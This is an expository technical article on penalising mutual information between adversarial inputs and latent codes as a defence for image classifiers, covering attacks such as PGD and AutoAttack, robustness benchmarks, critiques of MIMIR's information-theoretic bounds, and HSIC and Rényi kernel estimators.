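# Penalising mutual information between adversarial inputs and latent codes as a defence

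## Adversarial examples, latent codes and mutual information

A mutual information penalty is a term added to a neural network's training loss. It pushes the network towards an internal representation that carries little information about the input beyond what is needed for the task. Researchers have studied it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network misclassifies them. They hope that a representation that can hold little detail will leave out the alteration but keep the information that identifies the class. The defence draws on information theory and on research into attacking and hardening image classifiers.

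### Attacks and their budget

An adversarial input to a classifier with weights θ is x+δ, where x is an image with true label y and δ is a perturbation that an attacker chooses to make the classifier err. An attacker with no limits could replace the image entirely, so researchers set a perturbation budget ε and allow only δ that change no colour value by more than ε (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε). Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to eight steps.

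Apart from the budget, the usual threat model places few limits on the attacker. In *MIMIR*, which applies the penalty to vision transformers, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who has the architecture, weights and training data and can query the model without limit. They also consider an adaptive attacker, who uses knowledge of the defence to design the attack.

With that much access, finding δ becomes an optimisation problem. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, repeats one step:

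xᵗ⁺¹ = Proj( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here L is the classification loss, and its gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The attack moves every value by α in that direction, and Proj then clips any value outside the budget around the original x. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, start from a random point within the budget and, in one of their tests, take 20 steps with α = 0.007 on pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 is about 0.031 on that scale, so five steps can reach the edge of the budget from the original image. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from x.

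How well PGD does depends on the step size, the loss and the number of random restarts, and a careless choice can make a defence look strong. Gradient obfuscation, where the model's gradients mislead the attack, can have the same effect. AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) avoids manual tuning by running four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other targets particular wrong classes with a loss based on differences between the classifier's raw output scores. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses into a wrong class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradients. The classifier gets credit for an image only if all four attacks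 fail.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool, and RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, runs it on its entries. But *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature survey, cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Any robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate that a stronger attack could lower.

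### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is to train the network on attacks against itself. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, write the goal as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(h(x+δ; θ), y) ]

The network is h, its loss is ℓ, and E denotes the average over the data. Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so at each update PGD approximates it for every image in the batch, and the optimiser then takes an ordinary step on the weights. With ten PGD steps, each weight update needs ten extra forward and backward passes through the network, which is why the method takes so much compute.

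Two later variants that change the loss often come up in work on information penalties. TRADES (2019) combines a loss on the clean image with a penalty, weighted by β, on the difference between the network's predictions for the clean and attacked images. MART (2020) gives more weight to attacks on images the network gets wrong even without an attack. It also adds the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions for the clean and attacked images, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are.

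In the 2025 conference paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues tested several values of the TRADES weight β on CIFAR-10. Raising β from 2 to 6 cut clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and then fell to 70.69%. A larger β is usually expected to raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy, but raising it beyond 3 lowered both.

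### How robust current models are

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) sets three conditions for entry to its leaderboard. A model's gradients with respect to the input must generally be non-zero, its forward pass must be deterministic, and it must not run an optimisation loop at test time. Defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder to run. Some models trained with an information penalty draw the latent code at random at test time, so the rule against randomness would exclude them in that form.

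The table gives clean accuracy and the best known robust accuracy for some reference points on RobustBench. ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, uses the smaller perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
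| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TRADES (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MART (2020), with extra training data | 87.50% | 56.29% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leader: WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | No defence | 76.52% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Second: Swin-L (2023) | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leader: MIMIR Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from scale. The leading model is a very large convolutional network trained on 300 million synthetic images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks models by raw AutoAttack score and puts MeanSparse first, at 75.28%. MeanSparse adds an operator to that convolutional network after training, and an attack adapted to the operator lowered its score to 73.10%. A drop of two points is mild for this field, where another entry,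 k-Winners-Take-All, fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

The ImageNet leader, MIMIR, was trained with a mutual information penalty. But it leads the second model, a Swin-L trained adversarially without the penalty, by only 0.12 points, which is six of the 5,000 images in the leaderboard's ImageNet evaluation.

Some models outside the leaderboard score higher. Wu and colleagues report 74.97% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack for a large vision transformer, with 95.76% clean accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet for a model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images. Across the leaderboard, Bunzel finds a mean robust accuracy of only 53.44% on CIFAR-10 and 46.69% on ImageNet. The clean accuracy of these models is also lower than that of undefended networks with the same or a closely related architecture, by an average of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10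 and 8.52 on ImageNet.

### Latent codes and bits

An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a latent code z, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works from. In a classifier, z can be the output of any hidden layer, and the encoder is everything up to and including that layer. In an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, a second part, the decoder, rebuilds the input from z.

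Information theory measures how much z reveals about the input. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty in a random quantity A:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The entropy H(A) measures the uncertainty about a variable A. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among ten equally likely classes has log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Mutual information, I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), is how much knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A, where H(A|B) is the entropy that remains. It is zero exactly when A and B are independent. Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C), is how much knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A when C is already known.

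In a toy example, an input consists of two independent fair coin flips, one for shape and one for texture, and the class y is the shape. The input has 2 bits of entropy, and an encoder can do one of four simple things with it.

| What the code z keeps | Bits about the input, I(x;z) | Bits about the class, I(y;z) | Bits about the input once the class is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and texture | 2 | 1 | 1 |
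| Shape only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Texture only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing (a constant) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the last two columns add up to the first because I(x;z) = I(y;z) + I(x;z|y). This holds whenever the code depends on the label only through the input, as it does in any ordinary classifier. The second and third rows matter most for the defence. Both codes carry 1 bit about the input, so a penalty on I(x;z) penalises them equally, although one classifies perfectly and the other is useless. The loss therefore needs another term to distinguish them.

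### What the attack adds to the chain

Now suppose an attacker replaces the texture with the result of a fresh coin flip before encoding. An encoder that keeps both features still carries 2 bits about its input, x+δ, but only 1 bit about the original x, because the new texture is independent of the old one.

The general rule behind this is the data processing inequality. If C depends on A only through B, then I(A;C) ≤ I(B;C): no processing of B can create information about A that B lacked. An attack on a network produces such a chain, x → x+δ → z, because the encoder works from x+δ and has no other access to x. Hence

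I(x;z) ≤ I(x+δ;z)

and the inequality holds however cleverly the attacker chose δ. Xu and colleagues use it to justify a penalty on the right-hand side: pushing the larger quantity down puts a cap on the smaller one too. The same reasoning puts the label under that cap, since I(y;z) ≤ I(x+δ;z) as well. A code that classifies ten equally common classes without error on attacked inputs needs at least 3.32 bits about those inputs, and for a thousand classes it needs 9.97.

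### From the bottleneck to the penalty

The idea of trading these quantities against each other is older than its use as a defence. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 1999, and Korshunova and colleagues write it as

minimise −I(z;y) + β · I(z;x)

By this measure, a good code is informative about the label and otherwise as short as possible. Papers differ in where they put β. Xu and colleagues put it on the label term, so a large β means less compression in their formula, whereas here it means more. Alemi and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks trained with a bottleneck objective resisted adversarial examples better, and most later work on the defence starts from that result.

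In its generic form the defence adds one term to whatever loss the network already has:

loss = task loss + λ · Î(x+δ; z)

The hat marks an estimate. Nobody can compute the exact value for images, so researchers use kernel measures or variational bounds instead. The task loss may be cross-entropy on the labels or, as in MIMIR, the error in reconstructing the clean image from the code of its attacked version. Wang and colleagues compute the penalty on clean inputs, sum it over all layers and add a term that rewards dependence between each layer and the label.

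The argument for expecting any protection from the penalty is that a perturbation can take far more information to describe than the class. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. At a budget of 8/255, each can shift by any whole number of steps from −8 to +8, so fully describing an arbitrary perturbation takes more than 12,000 bits, against 3.32 for the class. If the penalty leaves the code only a few bits, training will tend to use them for information that lowers the task loss, rather than for the details of δ, which do not lower it.

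An attacker can still succeed when little of the perturbation reaches the latent code, because changing the one bit that separates a cat from a dog is enough. Even a very short code can flip under a small perturbation. Korshunova and colleagues point out that a bottleneck loss does not explicitly penalise errors on perturbed inputs within the budget, which leaves the network free to put its decision boundaries close to the data. Computing the task loss on attacked inputs would penalise those errors, but that is adversarial training, and it becomes hard to tell whether any robustness comes from that loss or from the mutual information penalty.

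Too large a λ causes a different problem, because it can push the network towards a constant code. Such a code minimises the penalty but carries no information about the perturbation or the class, so a ten-class network that relies on it is right a tenth of the time. Wang and colleagues keep their label term because minimising dependence on the input alone would also remove information the classifier needs. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Korshunova and colleagues had to exclude training runs whose accuracy had collapsed to chance, and most of these came from the models with the strongest compression.

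## What the penalty removes, and whether that bounds error

The argument for this defence depends on the assumption that lowering I(x+δ;z) removes the perturbation from the code. One can check this assumption by splitting I(x+δ;z) into information about the image and information about the perturbation.

### Image and perturbation in the same code

Suppose the code z depends only on x+δ, and perhaps on noise that the network itself adds. Then knowing x and δ separately gives no more information about z than knowing their sum, so I(x+δ;z) = I(x,δ;z). The chain rule for mutual information turns this into

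I(x+δ;z) = I(x;z) + I(δ;z|x)

Here I(x;z) is the information the code carries about the original image, and I(δ;z|x) is the information it carries about the perturbation once that image is known. The two terms add up exactly to the mutual information between the adversarial input and the code, however the attacker chose δ.

A one-dimensional example shows how the penalty's effect is divided among the information terms. Let x be Gaussian with variance 1, let δ be an independent Gaussian with variance 0.01, and let the code be x+δ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². The total mutual information between x+δ and the code is then ½ log₂(1 + 1.01/σ²), and similar formulas give the other terms. The network can lower the total by increasing σ².

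| Variance of code noise | Bits about the attacked input | Bits about the image | Bits about the perturbation, image known | Bits about the perturbation, image unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.34 | 2.84 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 1.74 | 1.67 | 0.07 | 0.007 |

Most of the information that the extra noise removes here is about the image: 1.17 of the 1.60 bits, against 0.43 about the perturbation. But the perturbation loses a larger share of its bits (86%, against 41% for the image) because it is small compared with the noise. This gives some support to the idea that compression affects the perturbation most.

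A code that carries fewer bits about δ also doesn't necessarily move less under attack. Suppose the classifier uses the sign of z, the image sits at x = 0.15, and the attacker picks δ = −0.2. With noise variance 0.01, the classifier is wrong 7% of the time without the attack and 69% of the time with it. With noise variance 0.1, it is wrong 32% and 56% of the time. The attack adds fewer errors at the higher variance, but only because the classifier already gets the clean image wrong so often. If the network drops the noise at test time, the attack succeeds every time in both cases.

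The outcome can be better in the earlier coin example, where the image has a shape and a texture. If the attacker uses a third coin to decide whether to flip the texture, a code that keeps both features has 2 bits, of which 1 is about the original image and 1 is about the attacker's coin once the image is known. Dropping the texture removes the attacker's bit and keeps the other. How much harm the penalty does therefore depends on whether the perturbation affects features that the encoder can do without, and the one-number example has no such feature.

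### Where MIMIR's split goes wrong

Xu and colleagues use a simpler equation to explain why their penalty should work. For independent x and δ, they write

I(x+δ;z) = I(x;z) + I(δ;z)

They then argue that learning to reconstruct the clean image maximises a lower bound on I(x;z), so any reduction in the total must come from I(δ;z). But the equation fails in both examples above. In the Gaussian case with noise variance 0.01, the left-hand side is about 3.34 bits and the right-hand side about 2.84. With the coins, the left-hand side is 2 bits for a code that keeps both features, but the right-hand side is only 1, because without the original texture, nobody can tell from the code whether the attacker flipped it.

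The general relation between the two perturbation terms is

I(δ;z|x) = I(δ;z) + I(δ;x|z) − I(δ;x)

Independence between x and δ makes I(δ;x) zero but not I(δ;x|z), because x and δ become dependent once z is known. For example, if z is 1.1, a smaller x makes a larger δ more likely. I(δ;x|z) accounts for the missing 0.49 bits in the Gaussian example and the missing bit in the coin example.

The argument can be repaired by using I(δ;z|x) instead. If reconstruction held I(x;z) fixed, every bit the penalty removed would be about the perturbation. But the loss doesn't hold it fixed. The weight λ trades reconstruction error against the penalty, so the network can discard some image detail, as the noisy code did above.

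The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because attackers compute δ from the image. If the attack is a fixed function of x for given weights, then x determines δ, so I(δ;z|x) is zero and I(x+δ;z) equals I(x;z). Everything in the code then counts as information about the original image, including the pattern that fools the classifier, so the penalty cannot single out the perturbation.

The fast gradient sign method comes very close to this case, since its perturbation depends only on the image, the label and the weights. PGD from a random starting point leaves some randomness in δ, but this mostly reflects the starting point. MIMIR's pre-training attack has a budget of 8 and takes one step of size 10. If the start is uniform within the budget and the gradient signs don't depend on it, about five in eight colour values end up at the edge of the budget. The image still determines the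 signs, which are what make the perturbation harmful.

The penalty has little to remove when perturbations are universal, meaning that the same pattern works on many images. Xu and colleagues call independence a mild assumption in this case. A single universal pattern is a constant, so it has no entropy and the code can hold no information about it. The penalty has something to remove only if the attacker picks at random from several patterns, and even 1,024 patterns give at most 10 bits.

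*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation* (2022) also separates natural from adversarial information, and it accepts that the noise depends on the image. It uses Venn diagrams to argue that this dependence has a tiny effect, because a prediction is either right or wrong, so the output overlaps mainly with the image or mainly with the noise. But the diagrams don't put a numerical limit on the effect. When the noise is a function of the image, adding I(δ;z) to I(x;z) counts all of I(δ;z) twice.

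### MIMIR's bounds on disagreement

Xu and colleagues also connect I(x+δ;z) to an error rate. They apply a classifier F, trained on clean images, to both the attacked image x+δ and the decoder's reconstruction x_re, and define p_e as the probability that the two predicted labels differ. They expect a good autoencoder to have a high p_e, because the attack fools F on x+δ and the reconstruction undoes the attack. They aim to show that lowering I(x+δ;z) encourages a high p_e.

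The lower bound on I(x+δ;z) starts from the data processing inequality. One label comes from x+δ and the other from z, so the two labels cannot share more information than x+δ and z do. Fano's inequality then limits how uncertain F(x+δ) can be once F(x_re) is known. It takes at most H_b(p_e) bits to learn whether the two labels differ, where H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). If they do differ, it takes at most log₂(k−1) more bits to learn which of the other k−1 labels is the right one. Hence

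H(F(x+δ)) − H_b(p_e) − p_e · log₂(k−1) ≤ I(x+δ;z)

The upper bound rests on the Hellman-Raviv inequality and on an extra assumption discussed below:

I(x+δ;z) ≲ H(F(x+δ)) − 2p_e

For ten equally likely predicted labels, the two formulas give these values.

| Disagreement rate p_e | Lower bound (bits) | Claimed upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 0.1 | 2.54 | 3.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
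| 0.9 | 0 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.32 |

The lower bound is correct. It implies that if a code holds at most 0.74 bits about the attacked input, the two labels must disagree at least half the time. But once the code holds 3.32 bits, the bound allows any disagreement rate. A working autoencoder's code must hold far more than that for the decoder to rebuild an image, so the bound does not limit its disagreement rate.

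Disagreement between F's labels for an attacked image and its reconstruction is also a poor measure of success. If F labels an attacked cat a dog, the labels differ whether it labels the reconstruction a cat or a frog. When F's predictions on the attacked images are spread evenly over ten classes, a decoder that ignores its input and always draws the same cat gives a p_e of 0.9, the value at which the lower bound reaches zero. Yet F's label for the reconstruction matches the original image's true class only a tenth of the time, if the classes are equally common.

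Fano's inequality sets a lower bound on the error of whoever does the guessing. *An Extension of Fano's Inequality for Characterizing Model Susceptibility to Membership Inference* (2020) applies it to an attacker who tries to work out from a network's activations or outputs whether an example was in the training data. Low mutual information helps the defender there because it forces the attacker to make mistakes. A robust classifier has to do the guessing itself, so a lower bound on error works against the defender.

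The upper bound has more serious faults. By the Hellman-Raviv inequality, the error rate of the best possible guess is at most half the remaining entropy. Xu and colleagues apply this to F(x_re), which need not be the best guess of F(x+δ). Suppose the attack makes F call every cat a dog, every dog a frog, and so on round the ten classes, while the autoencoder reconstructs every original image perfectly. The labels always differ, so p_e = 1. But F(x+δ) can be worked out from the reconstruction by moving one class along, so no entropy remains. The inequality in the proof, 2p_e ≤ H(F(x+δ)|x_re), then becomes 2 ≤ 0.

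The proof also assumes that I(F(x+δ);x_re) is nearly equal to I(x+δ;z). The first term involves a single label and cannot exceed 3.32 bits. The second measures all the information the code holds about the image, which is 15.6 bits if 50,000 equally likely images all have different codes. The two could be nearly equal only if the code held almost nothing except F's predicted label, and no decoder could rebuild an image from that.

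The claimed bound rules out the method's intended result. If the attack always fools F and F classifies every reconstruction correctly, then p_e = 1 and the formula allows at most 1.32 bits of mutual information, but classifying ten equally common classes without error takes at least 3.32 bits. MIMIR's robust accuracy may still be real, but the evidence for it has to come from the experiments, because these bounds don't explain it.

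### Encoders without noise

In the Gaussian example, the code noise kept the total finite. Reducing the noise variance to 0.0001 raises the total to 6.65 bits, and reducing it to 0.000001 raises it to 9.97 bits. Without noise the total is infinite, because a real number recorded with perfect precision has infinitely many digits. Most image classifiers have no code noise at test time, so the same image always produces the same code.

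Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that the mutual information between input and code is infinite for almost every choice of weights in a deterministic network if the inputs have a continuous distribution and the activation functions are sigmoid, tanh or leaky ReLU. An exact penalty would be infinite before and after each training step, so minimising it makes no sense.

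Digital images can take only finitely many values, and any training set is finite, so the mutual information is finite too. But it is no easier to train on. For a deterministic encoder on a finite set, it depends only on which images share a code. As long as all N images have different codes, it is log₂ N, or 15.6 bits for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, whatever the weights are. It changes only in jumps, when two codes merge or separate. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no direction for changing the weights. Amjad and Geiger point to earlier experiments in which the value stayed at log N throughout training. ReLU units, which output zero over whole regions of input, can produce the same flat steps even with continuous inputs.

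A finite value would not determine whether a network is robust either. In one of Amjad and Geiger's examples, one class lies in a thin strip along the horizontal axis from 0 to ½, and the other in a thin strip along the vertical axis from ½ to 1. One neuron adds the two coordinates and uses a threshold of 0.5. Another uses only the vertical coordinate, with a threshold of 0.25. Both classify the clean points the same way, and with equally common classes both outputs carry 1 bit. But if an attacker pushes a point of the vertical class from a height of 0.5 down to 0.45, only the neuron that adds the coordinates misclassifies it. The bottleneck objective gives the two networks the same score, so optimising it does not favour the robust one.

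As remedies, Amjad and Geiger propose making the network stochastic, including the final decision in the calculation, or replacing mutual information with a better-behaved quantity. Continuous noise makes I(x;z) finite. It also makes the label term reward the network for moving apart classes that the noise could blur together. They conclude that earlier successes with bottleneck training must be due to changes like these and not to the bottleneck principle. On that view, a network trained with noise and a penalty should be compared with one trained with the same noise and no penalty.

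Whether noise makes mutual information finite also depends on the kind of noise. In *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) studied dropout, which multiplies a layer's outputs by random numbers. The common binary form switches units on or off. Some masks still let exact values through, so mutual information for continuous inputs stays infinite unless the masks block the signal altogether, and any finite estimate is, in their words, "infinitely wrong". Continuous noise, such as multiplication by Gaussian numbers, makes the value finite under mild conditions. They didn't study the random patch masking that MIMIR uses in pre-training, but it also has a finite number of patterns and leaves the visible patches at full precision, so mutual information probably stays infinite there too.

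MIMIR avoids the infinity by penalising a kernel measure of dependence instead. This measure can fall smoothly while the true I(x+δ;z) of a deterministic encoder stays at its maximum, so the bounds in the previous subsection, even the valid one, don't apply to the quantity that MIMIR reduces.

More recent work shows that low mutual information can be ambiguous even when the quantity is well defined. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, built a toy model in which codes scatter around a centre for each class and Gaussian noise is added. Information about the input, given the class, was low if the noise was strong or if the codes clustered tightly, but strong noise did not bring the codes of a class closer together. They then examined around 500 trained networks on five datasets and found that the relation between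 information and clustering was nonlinear and changed sign under some training settings. Tight clusters can leave space between classes to absorb a perturbation, but a network that lowers its penalty by increasing the noise need not have that space.

### Maximising information in the worst case

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, start from the opposite principle. They want the code to carry as much information as possible about its input even after an attack. For an encoder g, they define representation vulnerability as the largest loss of information that an attacker can cause:

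RV_ε(g) = sup over X′ of [ I(X;g(X)) − I(X′;g(X′)) ]

X is the clean input, and X′ ranges over the distributions of inputs that an attacker can create by changing each image within the budget ε. The definition does not use labels. The clean information minus RV is the worst-case information, the least that the code can carry about an attacked input.

Suppose the attacker in the coin example can set the texture at will but cannot change the shape. If the attacker sets every texture to heads, the texture carries no information.

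| What the code keeps | Clean information (bits) | Worst-case information (bits) | Representation vulnerability (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and texture | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shape only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Texture only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case measure distinguishes a code that keeps only shape from one that keeps only texture, which a penalty on mutual information with clean inputs does not. It needs no labels, because the attacker's budget determines which feature survives the attack.

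Zhu and colleagues prove two results about classifiers built on such a code. The narrower one covers two Gaussian classes and a code that is the sign of a linear function. In this case, vulnerability rises with the gap between the adversarial and clean error rates. The printed theorem swaps its lower and upper bounds, but the steps of the proof give a usable version. If the attack adds 40 percentage points of error, the vulnerability is between 0.12 and 0.53 bits.

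The other result holds for any encoder and any classifier on top of it, provided that the k classes are equally common:

adversarial error ≥ 1 − (worst-case information + 1) / log₂ k

The proof applies the data processing inequality and a simplified form of Fano's inequality to the chain from label to image, attacked image, code and prediction. Unlike MIMIR's p_e, the error here is measured against the true label, so a code with too little worst-case information makes robust classification impossible. High worst-case information is therefore necessary for robustness, but the theorem does not show that it is sufficient.

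Zhu and colleagues used a neural network to estimate these quantities for the final-layer scores of CIFAR-10 networks. The highest worst-case value, for an adversarially trained DenseNet121, was 1.08 nats (1.56 bits), which would cap robust accuracy at 77.0%. The caps were about 75% for adversarially trained models, whose measured robust accuracy was around 50%, and about 30% for standard models, whose measured robust accuracy was close to zero.

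These caps are only as reliable as the information estimates, which look too low. Standard models had at most 1.25 nats of estimated clean information. The same formula would then limit their clean accuracy to 84.4%, but a small standard network in the same study reached 86.33%. By Amjad and Geiger's theorem, a deterministic network's true clean information can even be infinite for continuous inputs. The estimates therefore cover only the information that the estimator detected. By that measure, adversarially trained models had more clean information than standard ones, up to 1.75 nats against 1.25, which fits poorly with the idea that robust networks are robust because they carry less information.

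Zhu and colleagues also trained encoders without labels to maximise worst-case information, then trained a small two-layer classifier on top. They measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD at 8/255, a much weaker test than AutoAttack.

| Encoder training | Classifier training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise clean information | Standard | 58.77% | 0.22% |
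| Maximise clean information | Adversarial | 29.75% | 15.08% |
| Maximise worst-case information | Standard | 62.54% | 14.06% |
| Maximise worst-case information | Adversarial | 52.34% | 31.52% |
| Whole network trained with labels | Adversarial | 70.71% | 40.50% |

Changing the encoder's objective doubled robust accuracy and raised clean accuracy by more than 22 points, with an adversarially trained classifier in both cases. Some of that gain may come from training the encoder on perturbed images, which the clean-information objective does not use. Full adversarial training with labels did better on both measures.

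*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) gives another reason not to discard information indiscriminately, which is that a network can also fail by not responding to changes that should affect its prediction. The paper's method uses an invertible network, which preserves all information about the input, and splits the output into class scores and a remainder. Training increases the information about the label in the scores and decreases it in the remainder. The aim is to put the label information where the classifier uses it, without changing the total.

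In theory, the penalty works against the worst-case objective. Any attack within the budget produces one of the distributions X′, so worst-case information can never exceed I(x+δ;z). Reducing I(x+δ;z) therefore lowers an upper bound on the quantity that Zhu and colleagues try to raise. By their theorem, the 73.71% robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench requires at least 1.45 bits of worst-case information, so a penalty that took I(x+δ;z) below 1.45 bits would make that accuracy impossible.

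An image can carry thousands of bits, far more than that floor, so the two aims can coexist. Neither is adequate alone. The penalty favours a constant code, and the worst-case objective gives its highest score to an encoder that copies its input, which leaves the classifier with the original problem. In the coin example, the worst-case objective rules out the texture-only code but scores the other two informative codes equally, at 1 bit each. Adding a small penalty on total information would break the tie in favour of the code that keeps only the shape.

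## Kernel estimators: HSIC and matrix-based Rényi information

Gradient descent needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the network's weights, but the exact mutual information between inputs and a deterministic encoder's codes does not change smoothly. Many defences therefore use a substitute based on distances. Across a batch, it measures to what extent nearby inputs have nearby codes. Two such substitutes are the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005, and matrix-based Rényi information (I_α), which gives a result in bits. Xu and colleagues tried both in MIMIR and kept HSIC for their main experiments. Wang and colleagues use HSIC in HBaR (HSIC bottleneck as regularizer), their defence for ordinary classifiers.

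### Kernel matrices

Both estimators start from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(a,b) = exp(−‖a−b‖² / 2σ²)

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 when two points are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its width σ sets how quickly it falls, with a value of 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at 3σ.

Scoring every pair of inputs in the batch gives an N × N matrix K, and scoring every pair of codes gives another, L. The two have the same size even if an input has 3,072 values and a code has ten, so one can compare them entry by entry.

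Four points are enough to follow the calculation. Suppose the inputs form two pairs, with kernel value 1 within a pair and 0 between pairs. The rows of K are then (1,1,0,0), (1,1,0,0), (0,0,1,1) and (0,0,1,1). The encoder can do one of three things:

- A pair-keeping code has the same kernel matrix as the inputs, so L = K.
- A constant code maps all four inputs to one point, so every entry of L is 1.
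- A crossed code puts one member of each pair in one group and the remaining two points in another, so its groups are independent of the pairs.

### HSIC: centre, multiply and add

The first step is to centre each matrix by subtracting the row mean and the column mean from every entry, then adding the mean of the whole matrix. In matrix notation this is K̄ = HKH, where H = I − 11ᵀ/N. Centring removes any similarity that all points share, which cannot help to tell them apart. All the means of K are 0.5 here, so the centred entries are +0.5 within pairs and −0.5 between them.

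Next, multiply the two centred matrices entry by entry, add up the products and divide by N²:

HSIC = (1/N²) · tr(KHLH) = (1/N²) · Σ K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the pair-keeping code, all 16 products are 0.25, so HSIC is 4/16 = 0.25. For the constant code, every entry of L̄ is zero, so HSIC is zero. For the crossed code, eight products are +0.25 and eight are −0.25, so HSIC is again zero.

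Ma, Lewis and Kleijn (2019), in *The HSIC Bottleneck*, replace mutual information with HSIC in the bottleneck objective to train classifiers without backpropagation. They explain that the HSIC estimate is large when each point's similarities to the rest of the batch follow the same pattern in both variables' kernel matrices. With unlimited data and Gaussian kernels, HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent. Intuitively, the series expansion of the exponential contains every power of the data, so every kind of dependence has some effect on HSIC.

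A linear kernel, which is the inner product of two vectors, detects only correlation. HBaR uses Gaussian kernels for images and codes but a linear kernel for labels. The linear kernel loses nothing here, because each label is a vector with a 1 in the position of its class and 0s elsewhere, so the inner product of two labels is 1 if their classes match and 0 if they don't.

### I_α: entropy from eigenvalues

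Matrix-based Rényi information uses the same two matrices without centring them. Dividing K by its trace, which is N for a Gaussian kernel, gives a matrix whose eigenvalues μ₁, …, μ_N are non-negative and add up to 1. The method treats them like probabilities and computes an entropy:

H_α(K) = 1/(1−α) · log₂ Σ μᵢ^α

If a batch splits into m equal groups, with kernel value 1 within groups and 0 between them, then m eigenvalues equal 1/m and the rest are zero. The entropy is therefore log₂ m bits, the same as for a choice among m equally likely options.

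The joint entropy comes from the elementwise product K∘L, in which two points count as similar only if both their inputs and their codes are similar. After division by its trace, the same formula applies, and

I_α = H_α(K) + H_α(L) − H_α(K∘L)

In the example, the inputs have 1 bit of entropy. The pair-keeping code also has 1 bit, and since K∘L = K, the joint entropy is 1 bit, so I_α = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The constant code has no entropy and leaves the joint entropy at 1 bit, so I_α = 0. With the crossed code, no two points are similar in both input and code, so K∘L is the identity matrix. Dividing it by its trace gives four eigenvalues of ¼ and a joint entropy of 2 bits, so I_α = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

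The parameter α sets how the eigenvalues are weighted, with a larger α giving more weight to the largest ones. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches Shannon's entropy, −Σ μᵢ log₂ μᵢ. It is undefined at exactly 1, but a value such as 1.01 gives a near-Shannon result. Setting α = 2 avoids computing eigenvalues, because Σ μᵢ² equals the sum of the squared entries of the normalised matrix. The choice of α makes no difference for the three codes above, since all the non-zero eigenvalues in each matrix are equal. Xu and colleagues give the formula but not the α or the kernel width they used, which makes their I_α results hard to reproduce. The measure I_α also differs from the Rényi divergence that appears in some variational bounds.

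### A zero can hide a successful attack

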